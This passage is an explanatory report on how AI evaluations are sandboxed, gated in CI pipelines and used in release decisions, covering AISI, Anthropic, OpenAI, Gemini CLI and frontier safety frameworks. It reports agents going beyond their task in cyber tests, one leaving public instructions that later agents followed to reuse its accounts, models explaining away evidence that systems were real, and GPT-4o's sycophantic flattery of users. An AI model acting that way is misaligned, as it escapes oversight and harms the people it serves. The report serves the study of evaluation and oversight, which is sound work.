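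Starting each rollout on a fresh machine doesn't isolate it from earlier rollouts if agents have open internet access, because resetting the machine doesn't undo what earlier agents did online. One of AISI's agents left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents working on the same challenge found and followed the instructions.

### Pauses and new rules

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident on 28 July. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluation activity that week. So for about two months, developers couldn't have had AISI run those tests on new models. Irregular also paused the affected evaluations.

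Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own cyber evaluations, but had resumed both by the end of August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic has since moved its riskiest cyber tests into stronger sandboxes and added a monitor that can block an agent's action before it happens. OpenAI described monitoring of complete agent transcripts when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

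Outside organizations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have more to do before they begin:

- They should run the test without internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
- They should have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- They should confirm that the task has a solution.
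- They should tell the model what it may and may not attack, and have a monitor watching throughout.

The solvability check matters because agents that can't find the intended solution tend to look for another one. AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some of its runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions, so the misconfiguration can't fully explain the behavior.

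These changes made dangerous-capability tests rarer for a month or two and have probably made them slower to set up since. None of the organizations has published how much time the new checks take. The checks haven't stopped the work, since AISI completed 23 runs with the two Astra models on Zero Energy by the start of December. Most of the extra effort goes into preparing an environment rather than into each rollout, which gives testers a reason to reuse an environment they have already checked rather than build a new one.

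Skipping the checks can be expensive. Three investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in API credits to find out what had happened there.

### Realism against safety

A closed network removes most of the danger to outsiders, but it also removes the internet access that real attackers have. An agent that fails a test might have succeeded with a tool it could have downloaded, so a failure proves less than a success, as it does with a small token budget. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is building finer controls into its ranges, which could let an agent reach, for example, one software library and nothing else. Testers can also copy likely tools into the sandbox beforehand, but they have to guess which ones a new model would need.

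Isolation can reduce realism in less obvious ways. In Zero Energy, AISI switched off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login credentials, because they worked badly inside the range's virtual machines. The agents' goal was to obtain an administrator's credential, so switching off these protections may have made their job easier. The range also had automated defenses but no security staff watching for intruders. Zorz notes that it also lacked the cloud services most companies use.

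The problem is harder when the test is about a model's willingness to do harm. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A more convincing simulation would help, but testing the same behavior on real targets would be indefensible.

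A fault in the environment can make a model look either more or less capable than it is. The router error in Zero Energy made the range easier. If a target server goes offline, the task becomes impossible, and a careless tester will record that the model lacks the skill. Until April 2026, MLE-bench evaluations that started at the same time with different hardware settings could overwrite each other's configuration files, so an agent could have run on the wrong kind of machine. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI reported success in every completed run, but counting the interrupted run as a failure would have lowered the model's score from 100% to 92%.

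An obvious fault in the environment can also distract people from a fault in the model. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the prompts stated incorrectly that the models had no internet access and the models kept calling their surroundings a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real.

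Anthropic reached that view by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs and changing what they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorized the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented much of its behavior. Claude Mythos 5 barely changed its behavior when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

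## How test pipelines sort evaluations into blocking and optional

A team that has built a sandbox and obtained the right keys still has to decide when a test runs and whether a failure stops anything. On most projects, a few lines in a configuration file set both, and changing one word there can turn a blocking test into one that only reports its results.

### The sorting devices

| Device | How it works | Effect on an evaluation |
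|---|---|---|
| Required check | An administrator makes the check a condition for merging | A failure blocks the merge |
| `continue-on-error` | The server runs the test but disregards a failure | People can see the result, but it stops nothing |
| Time limit | The server kills any run that takes too long | A long evaluation never finishes |
| Test label | A programmer tags a test, for example as "slow" or "external API", and the usual command skips that tag | The evaluation runs only when someone asks for it |
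| Path filter | The server checks which folders a change affects | The evaluation runs only for changes to certain folders |
| Schedule | The server starts the test at a set time, usually at night | The result arrives after the merge |

Zed's *run_agent_evals*, a workflow that tests the code editor's AI agent, combines several of these mechanisms. It runs every night and on pull requests labeled "run-eval". It repeats the tasks eight times, one run after another, and GitHub stops the job after 60 minutes, so one pass through all the tasks has to take less than seven and a half minutes. If Zed's developers added longer tasks, they would have to raise the limit, cut the repeats or run tasks in parallel. Making the job a required check wouldn't force it to run on an unlabeled pull request, because GitHub treats a skipped check as satisfied.

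A project can also use `continue-on-error` to try out a new check before deciding whether to require it. timetobuildbob's *Eval as CI* describes such a check for gptme, an open-source agent. Three tests with a small Claude model take under 90 seconds and cost two to five cents, or about $2.50 a month for 50 pull requests. A path filter limits them to changes that could affect the agent's behavior. The results appear as a comment on the pull request, but a chance failure can't block a merge. After 30 days, the project may make the check required if its false-positive rate is below 10%. Fifty runs give only a rough estimate of that rate. If two of them were false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

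### What runs when nobody chooses

A CI server marks a test as passed or failed based on its exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. The small open-source tool eval-harness returns a failing code if an evaluation crashes, but not if the model scores badly. To block on low scores, a developer has to add a few lines that read the score from a report and compare it with a minimum, which is 0.80 in the tool's example. A team that copies only the basic command gets a check that passes at any score.

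The tool's documentation also recommends that free, fast metrics block a pull request, while model judges, larger datasets and adversarial tests run at night and raise an alert. The adversarial tests are the closest of these to safety testing, and a team that follows the recommendation will merge changes before running them.

According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, by default the project's test command runs tests that download datasets but skips slow tests, such as those that build containers. A developer who runs the command without changing these defaults will therefore learn that a dataset has disappeared, but not that a container no longer builds. The project also points people who write their own evaluations to a starter template, whose CI checks code style and builds the package but doesn't run the tests until the author adds a job for them.

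Switching off a test that runs by default leaves a record in the project's history that a reviewer can question, but if nobody turns on a test that is off by default, there is no record and no failed check on any pull request. GitHub Copilot Chat avoids this problem by failing any pull request that lacks a stored model answer.

### How Gemini CLI promotes an evaluation

Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent for the command line, has an unusually well-documented system for sorting evaluations. Mullen (NTaylorMullen) and Gunderman (gundermanc), who advise against blocking pull requests on single runs, both work on Gemini CLI. According to Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review*, the project still had weekly releases in October 2026, although Google had stopped accepting personal accounts in June.

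Gemini CLI's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* describes evaluations that check what the agent does, such as which tools it calls and whether it avoids destructive commands. They don't check the agent's wording because it varies too much. Each evaluation has one of three policies: `ALWAYS_PASSES`, `USUALLY_PASSES` or `USUALLY_FAILS`. Only `ALWAYS_PASSES` evaluations run as a check on proposed changes.

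A new evaluation starts as `USUALLY_PASSES`, and the developers can promote it once nightly runs show it is stable. The guide gives no figure for how stable it has to be. Before submitting an evaluation, the author runs it at least three times, which catches only the most unstable ones. An evaluation that fails one run in five still has about an even chance of passing all three.

A separate program checks the form of each evaluation file without running a model. Eight kinds of error can block a merge, including a wrong file name, an empty prompt and a reference to a tool that doesn't exist. Marking a new evaluation `ALWAYS_PASSES` straight away only produces a warning. Contributors can usually merge a new evaluation even if it shows the agent misbehaving.

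The form checker is still useful for safety. One of its rules requires every evaluation to confirm that the agent made at least one tool call. Without this rule, an agent that crashed before doing anything would pass a test for avoiding destructive commands.

The nightly results cover several models, and the guide explains how to send them to a dashboard. *feat(evals): add overall pass rate row to eval nightly summary table* (gundermanc, March 2026) added the overall pass rate to the nightly summary so that people could spot declines at a glance. However, in a set of 50 evaluations, one that went from always passing to always failing would lower this average by only two percentage points.

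### Three demotions in ten days

In February 2026, the project's developers took several evaluations out of the merge check. On 9 February, *chore(evals): update validation_fidelity_pre_existing_errors to USUALLY_PASSES* (NTaylorMullen, 2026) relabeled a test of how the agent handles errors already in the code. The stated reasons were that the agent's behavior varied and that the change "prevents CI noise" while the project kept tracking the result as a quality metric. NTaylorMullen merged the change and requested a review in the same minute.

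Two days later, *test(evals): mark all save_memory evals as USUALLY_PASSES due to unreliability* (jerop, 2026) also demoted every test of the tool that stores facts for later sessions. This demotion took 26 minutes. The only reason jerop gave was unreliability, with a note that the evaluations were holding up another pull request, which added a planning feature.

On 18 February, a safety-relevant evaluation timed out because the model's servers were overloaded, and the failure blocked urgent changes. The evaluation tested whether the agent follows the right instruction when two conflict. *Disable failing eval test* (chrstnb, 2026) proposed switching it off temporarily. A reviewer asked for it to be marked `USUALLY_PASSES` instead, because that would also stop it from blocking merges.

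Each decision makes sense on its own, but none of the three pull requests includes a pass rate or any discussion of what the evaluation might have caught if it had remained blocking.

Some of the unreliability may have been temporary. In March, SandyTao520 (2026) reran the memory evaluations with six models, three times each, and all 18 jobs passed (*fix(evals): remove tool restrictions and add compile-time guards*). The true failure rate could still have been as high as about 15%, so this doesn't show that the evaluations were ready to block merges again. Some of the tests had also been unrealistic because they gave the agent only the memory tool. SandyTao520 gave it the full set and changed the code so that an evaluation that restricts the tools no longer compiles.

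### A real regression and a narrower gate

On 2 March 2026, failing evaluations blocked merges again. According to gundermanc (2026), in *ci(evals): only run evals in CI if prompts or tools changed*, the block was lifted first, as it would have been for a false alarm. An investigation then found that the failures came from a real regression in the agent, which gundermanc fixed.

gundermanc then made the evaluations required again, but only for changes to prompts or tools, "to minimize the impact of future failures". After a reviewer's suggestion, changes to the evaluations themselves also trigger them. If the script that looks for these changes hits an error, the evaluations run anyway.

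Changes in behavior are most likely to start in prompts and tools, but they can start elsewhere. For example, a developer could rewrite the code that shortens a long conversation before sending it to the model. If the new code dropped an instruction not to delete files, the path filter would still skip the evaluations and the change could merge. The filter can also block a developer for a failure they didn't cause. If an unannounced update to the model made an evaluation start failing, the next developer to edit a prompt would be unable to merge.

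In the discussion, gundermanc acknowledges that a change that breaks a `USUALLY_PASSES` evaluation can still merge. They considered having the check detect these regressions but preferred to make as many evaluations as possible stable enough to run on every change.

In April, the project added an approval step for expensive runs. *Alisa/approve button* (alisa-alisa, 2026) describes a small job that checks for changes to the agent's instructions and, if it finds any, posts a comment asking a maintainer to approve the evaluation. Approval also releases the API key, so the evaluation can run on a pull request from a fork. The small job runs only code the project has already accepted, but the maintainer still has to check the pull request's code for attempts to steal the key.

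### A dashboard on the release checklist

Gemini CLI's *Release confidence strategy* sets out what a version needed before a weekly release, as of December 2025. At the first level, the code must pass automatic checks: linting (which looks for style errors and common mistakes), type checks, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Some Windows tests use `continue-on-error`, so a failure doesn't block the release, though someone should investigate it. Another "must pass" test runs only after publication, so it can trigger a repair but can't prevent the release. In this test, a server installs the new version and requests its version number.

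The second level is human testing. Maintainers use a preview version for at least a week, and a release manager goes through a list of everyday actions, such as asking the agent to tell a joke or create a file.

Model evaluation comes at the third level, manual sign-off. Before promoting the preview to a stable release, someone opens an internal dashboard and confirms that the version's results are "within average eval runs". This is firmer than an ordinary dashboard because the checklist makes the check a condition of release, and it comes up every week. But the checklist sets no numeric threshold, so two release managers could look at the same dip and reach different decisions. It also doesn't describe any software that would stop a manager who forgot to look. And because each version is compared with the recent average, results could decline slowly over many releases and still pass.

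The checklist requires the end-to-end workflow to pass, and gundermanc edited that workflow in March. The most stable evaluations may now be able to block a release automatically, so the sign-off may no longer be the only protection.

### Tests that never meet a real model

Passing tests can be particularly misleading in a repository of safety evaluations. When someone proposes a change to Inspect Evals, the server runs the tests but skips the slow ones. A nightly job runs the heavy tests and looks for slow ones that contributors forgot to label. The unit tests use a mock model, and contributors are supposed to simulate the sandbox's replies in them instead of starting real containers.

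These tests check that the evaluation code loads the questions, passes them on and scores answers correctly. They don't use a real model, so they can't show whether one is dangerous. They still matter for safety, because a scoring bug that marked every answer harmless would invalidate every evaluation that used the code. To check that an evaluation works with a real model, contributors run it by hand on a few samples (ten in the guide's example).

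The German AI company Aleph Alpha maintains a framework for running evaluations. Aleph Alpha's *Testing* describes a quick command for contributors that skips tests that are slow, need a graphics processor or call an external API. But on every pull request, the CI server runs the slow tests, which take three or four minutes, and the graphics-processor tests, which take about 12. The whole set takes about 20 minutes. The slow tests are too slow for a developer who wants an answer every few minutes, but a company willing to pay for the hardware can still make them blocking.

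The external API tests don't appear in any of the groups Aleph Alpha lists. Its nightly jobs only rebuild stored copies of datasets and container images. The code that connects the framework to other companies' models may therefore go untested unless a developer decides to run the API tests.

### Giving slow tests the power to block

A slow test can block a release without delaying every merge. The simplest way is to release only versions that have already passed the test. OpenShift, for example, accepts a candidate version only if every blocking job succeeds. If a project instead runs the test at midnight and packages a release from the latest code at five in the afternoon, the release includes any changes merged in between, which the slow test didn't cover.

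Kubernetes' *Release Blocking Jobs* goes further by setting targets for repeated runs. A blocking job should finish within two hours, start at least every three hours and be able to pass three times in a row on the same version of the code. Three passes take nine hours, which leaves time for about two decisions a day near the end of a release. Kubernetes describes these figures as aspirational, but the process was still in use when Elder (2025) followed it to propose changes to the release dashboards in *Updating release blocking & informing alpha/beta coverage*.

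Results can also expire. For example, release software might require a stored result for the exact build and model version, and stop the release if that result is missing or more than two weeks old. Tying the result to the build accounts for the team's own changes, and the time limit accounts for a hosted model that may have changed without notice. A missing result has to count as a failure, or a broken nightly job would let untested releases through. The rule causes long delays when evaluations are slow. If a test takes two days and the team makes 40 changes a day, about 80 newer changes would have to wait for the next release. Kubernetes gets part of the same effect with less delay by judging each job on its runs from the past week.

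OpenShift sets a time limit on "informing" test jobs. A new job can gain this status after about three weeks if it passes at least 70% of the time, and its team can ask to make it blocking about six weeks later. If it is still informing after two releases, it should lose that status. This forces a decision about whether to make the job blocking, whereas a `USUALLY_PASSES` evaluation in Gemini CLI could keep that label indefinitely.

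Someone must also be responsible for responding when a test fails. To get informing status for a job, an OpenShift team must provide an alert channel and name a manager to contact if the job keeps failing. Once the job is blocking, the team is expected to respond to a failure within four working hours. In return, a central release team watches the job and reverts the change that broke it. Developers may not leave the faulty change in place while they write a fix. This revert rule is harder to apply to a model evaluation. A developer can undo a bad prompt in minutes, but the only way to revert a bad model snapshot is to keep using the old model, and a team that rents its model may have nothing to revert.

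Kubernetes requires anyone who wants to move a job into or out of the blocking group to supply data or an argument, and the release team lead and the job's owners must approve the move. Poor statistics trigger a review, but people make the final decision. Gemini CLI's February demotions would have needed more justification under these rules, though the evaluations might still have lost their blocking status.

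Blocking at release instead of at merge keeps daily work fast but makes faults harder to trace. A project with 40 changes a day has 280 to search after a week. Finding the fault by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining changes takes up to nine more runs, which would cost $45,000 at $5,000 a run. A single result that is wrong by chance can also send the search in the wrong direction. OpenShift's price guide reflects this tradeoff: the most expensive option finds a decline within hours, while the cheapest takes weeks.

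OpenShift's most expensive option runs a job many times in parallel and can detect a test whose pass rate has slipped from 99% to 85%. This option is the most like a good safety evaluation, but the developers don't expect to add more jobs of this kind. Most of their blocking jobs run once with up to two retries, which finds only near-permanent failures and would miss an agent that misbehaves occasionally. To catch smaller declines, the developers compare recent results with past ones, going back to the best a test has ever done. The standard therefore doesn't fall with each slightly worse release, as it would under Gemini CLI's comparison with the average.

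A narrow evaluation can sometimes block a merge. In an example from Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a coding agent's instruction file is missing a line about keeping the contents of requests and responses out of logs. The evaluation finds a customer's phone number in a log and fails. The reviewer sees which log entry caused the failure, and the line goes back into the file before the change merges. The evaluation can block the merge because ordinary code can recognize the logged response.

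### How Airbnb got from weeks to a day

Teams can also make a slow test faster instead of moving it. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* describes how Airbnb did this for a product based on a language model. Most of the weeks went into retraining the model, although the title refers to evaluation. The problem with evaluation was inconsistent results. Airbnb wanted to measure improvements of typically one to three percentage points, but the same judge's scores drifted by about one percent between runs on identical data. About three-quarters of the model-written reference answers also changed whenever the team regenerated them.

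The team's main remedy was to stop repeating work. More than half of the outputs from different candidate models were identical strings, so Airbnb began storing every reference answer and every judge's score. When a new candidate gives an answer the judge has already scored, the system reuses that score. It runs the judge only on answers that have changed, which are also the most likely to reveal a difference between models. A job that crashes partway through, for example at example 8,000, can also resume from that point.

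A stored score, like a fixed random seed, can preserve a mistake. In one of Saberidokht's examples, a judge scores the same answer anywhere from 0.45 to 0.88, and the store would keep whichever score came first. Storing scores would also save less for agents, because two long rollouts rarely match word for word.

To shorten retraining, Airbnb attaches a small patch to the model for each bug. A patch trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, compared with days for a full-size one. Before release, the patch must not worsen results in areas that experts have reviewed, and a person checks the outputs the system is unsure about. Airbnb then gives the patch to a small share of users first and withdraws it automatically if something goes wrong. The whole process takes less than a day. Saberidokht doesn't say how much of the time saved came from faster evaluation.

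Parts that passed these checks sometimes failed when combined, so Airbnb also runs a set of realistic inputs through the complete product for every release candidate. The set deliberately overrepresents rare languages and unusual inputs, includes cases from past incidents, and is small enough to run before each deployment.

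## How AI companies decide which evaluations can stop a release

People at the company, rather than a setting in a configuration file, decide whether a bad result stops the release of a whole model. They do this partly in advance, by choosing which evaluations count as blocking, and partly in discussions shortly before launch. Outsiders seldom learn how those decisions went, but OpenAI described both kinds of decision in unusual detail in May 2025, after an update to ChatGPT had gone wrong.

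### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

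By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI lists the reviews that a new version went through at the time:

| Review | What it examined | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user | Blocking |
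| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | Part of the safety review, but only for frontier models or risky new products |
| Hallucination and deception evaluations | Whether the model invents facts or misleads people | Mostly tracked progress |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, on fixed datasets | Informed the decision |
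| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to an experienced tester | Informed the decision |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of users prefers the new version | Informed the decision |

OpenAI's tests for malicious use could block a release, while it mostly just monitored the results of its tests for hallucination and deception. It had designed the blocking tests mainly to catch people who want to do harm, rather than to detect flattery, which harms people who come to the model for help.

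None of the evaluations in this process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. Infrastructure doesn't explain the gap, because a basic sycophancy test needs only a set of prompts and a grader, with no sandbox or restricted data. Georgetown Law links to two public datasets for such tests, one of them from Anthropic. Such datasets often check whether a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, so they might have missed a model that applauds someone for stopping their medication. But OpenAI could have written prompts about that too, at little cost.

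Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' impressions, but launched it because of the users' response, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

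The A/B test likely carried more weight because it could measure approval more precisely than a few testers with a vague feeling could. Georgetown Law reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the test, but one user in a thousand would be 500,000 people. If only 1% of them rated an answer, OpenAI would still know the approval rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

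However, the A/B tests measured users' approval precisely without showing whether the model had earned it by being useful or by flattering them. OpenAI had added a training reward for answers that users would mark with a thumbs-up, and the tests also counted thumbs-up ratings. A model trained this way will tend to do well on such a test in either case. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they were also more independent of the training.

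### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is rough measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model before release.

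If testers' impressions can block a launch, someone still has to decide how much concern is enough to block it. False alarms add up across testers, as they do across required tests. If each of five testers independently has a 10% chance of disliking a harmless update, about 41% of harmless updates will draw at least one complaint. OpenAI hasn't published a rule for making that decision, so the new arrangement looks more like a stricter manual sign-off than an automatic gate.

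According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July 2025 OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. It also had not disclosed which internal benchmarks a model must pass before release.

OpenAI has since widened the list of severe risks in its published rules. In April 2025 it had removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before deployment. A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework* included risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, alongside hacking and weapons. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, so regulation probably contributed to the change. The tiers concern severe, large-scale risks, so an update that merely flatters people might not reach any of them. In that case, the 2025 promise would still be the main protection.

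### Three frameworks as decision procedures

The largest developers' safety policies also specify when to assess a model for the most severe risks and who decides how to respond to the result. In METR's comparison of 12 companies' policies, all 12 cover accountability, nine cover how often to evaluate, and eight set conditions for halting development. The three best-known policies work quite differently.

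| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version found | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| What starts an assessment | A release that could plausibly reach a danger level | The calendar, or a significantly more capable model | Signs that a model is nearing a danger level |
| Early evidence | Automated evaluations | No fixed set of tests | Early-warning evaluations |
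| Slower evidence | Expert "deep dives" | Analysis by internal experts | A broader assessment of the model and its risks |
| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels for each of the areas it covers, which are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Automated evaluations give the first indication of a model's level. Deep dives, such as red teaming by experts or laboratory studies, then check whether the automated scores reflect the model's actual capabilities.

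This procedure can move quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert judgment. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the finding didn't keep the model off the market for long. Under the framework, though, the finding should have determined what safeguards the model needed.

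Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties risk analysis much less closely to the timing of releases. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some it uses only internally. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed. If a model that only its staff use is riskier, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognizing this, so employees may already be using the model when the analysis appears.

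Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. Anthropic states in the policy that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Under this policy, therefore, no single evaluation result automatically stops a release, however bad it is.

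Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the earlier version as a binary trigger. Once a model reached a certain threshold, Anthropic would stop training unless it could be certain of safety. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with more flexible responses, which still allow it to pause, partly on the grounds that a company gains little by stopping alone while its competitors continue. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, the company could always have revised its commitments, so the old trigger was never as binding as it looked.

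Google DeepMind starts with early-warning evaluations, which should raise an alarm before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. A broader analysis follows and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before the company deploys the model widely.

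At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, automated scores mainly determine how much further examination a model gets. People look more closely after a worrying score and then decide what to do, but they may not look any further if the score is reassuring. An automated test is therefore most dangerous when it misses an ability the model has, for instance because the token budget was too small.

Competition can also change the outcome. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic can argue that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose, but if that argument is a major factor in a decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report. *OpenAI rewrote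 its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI never specifies how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Without such a standard, a company can follow the whole procedure and still release a model on weak evidence.

### Testing a model before it is finished

When the final model is ready only a week before release, there isn't time to run a month-long study on it. Evaluators instead start the study on an earlier snapshot and hope the final model will behave in much the same way.

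Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example with well-documented dates. METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, after testing a snapshot of the model that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". On 9 November, 47 days later, Anthropic published them with the model's system card, the document that reports a model's test results. METR had concluded that the model was substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion mainly on one task, in which an agent speeds up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview.

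That conclusion would still hold if a later version were even more capable. But METR also judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, and further training could have made that judgment less reliable. As with small token budgets, failing to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one.

The GPT-4o update shows how much the last steps before release can matter. OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. In April 2025 the changes included better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward for user approval. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law also cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects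 on its behavior. Testing the final model without that message would have missed those effects.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, so it could have run a sycophancy test on the right version. The problem was that the tests it chose did not include one.

Some results probably carry over from one snapshot to the next better than others. A late round of training can easily make a model more agreeable or more likely to refuse, but it's less likely to teach it much virology. A company could therefore run a slow study of biological knowledge on an early snapshot and save its tests of behavior for the final version. It could also run the same quick tests on both versions. If the scores match, and the quick tests measure something closely related to what the slow study measured, the study's results probably still apply.

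Comparing a new model with an older one can save even more time. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic notes that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against people's interests) it had already assessed as very low. Because it also found no new worrying tendencies in Opus 5, Anthropic gave the model the same rating.

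The comparison spared Anthropic from building the whole case again, but it also made the new rating depend on the old one. By September, incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain, and in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. If the earlier assessment of Fable 5 was too optimistic, the assessment of Opus 5 probably was too. Anthropic changed its rating because of actions its models had taken by accident on real systems, and no planned evaluation had measured those actions.

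### When a score no longer settles the question

Automated evaluations are good at ruling out abilities. If a model can't solve short programming problems, it certainly can't replace a research team. Once a model solves nearly all of the problems, the test is saturated, and the developer can't tell from the score whether the model could replace a research team. The developer then needs a harder test or another kind of evidence.

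In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic responded by doing some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, whether or not a model had crossed it. It committed to report on the risk of sabotage by each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, acting because it could not rule out a Critical rating. When a test stops being informative and leaves the risk uncertain, this approach leads to more precautions, whereas waiting for proof of danger would lead to fewer.

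Staff surveys have filled part of the gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence behind that section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including an internal survey about how staff use the models, with follow-up conversations, and internal monitoring for signs that research is speeding up. Surveys cost little, and employees who work with a model all day see it fail on long, untidy projects that no benchmark covers.

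But the survey respondents work for the company that wants to release the model, and they may have trouble predicting what it could do with better tools. Small surveys are also imprecise. If none of 20 randomly chosen researchers thinks the model could replace a colleague, the share of all researchers who think so could still be as high as about 14%.

For METR's (2026) review of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few supplementary evaluations of its own over ten working days. METR would have had little need for the interview if the benchmark scores had been enough to settle the matter.

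Evaluating biology risks has also required judgment, but Anthropic has run the expensive studies there as well. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red teaming and two human uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario, alongside automated evaluations. So a well-funded company can complete some human studies before it publishes a system card, even if it doesn't have time for one as long as the eight-week laboratory trial.

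Two months later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

These two statements are compatible because, under the current policy, the threshold depends on whether a model can replace the scarce experts a weapons program would otherwise have to recruit, not on how much the model helps. People could therefore still disagree about whether a model had crossed it, even after a well-run uplift trial with a clear result. Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May, shortly before Mythos 5's June system card, to make it "better track the threat model of concern". Nothing published shows that it did so to allow Mythos 5's release, but a company that can reword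 a threshold just before a close decision has more freedom than one whose threshold is fixed.

### The threshold Anthropic met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, without any model having failed a test. Under its policy, either Anthropic's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible major cause.

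Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, normal progress in computing power and methods together makes training nine times more effective each year. Doubling that rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in a year.

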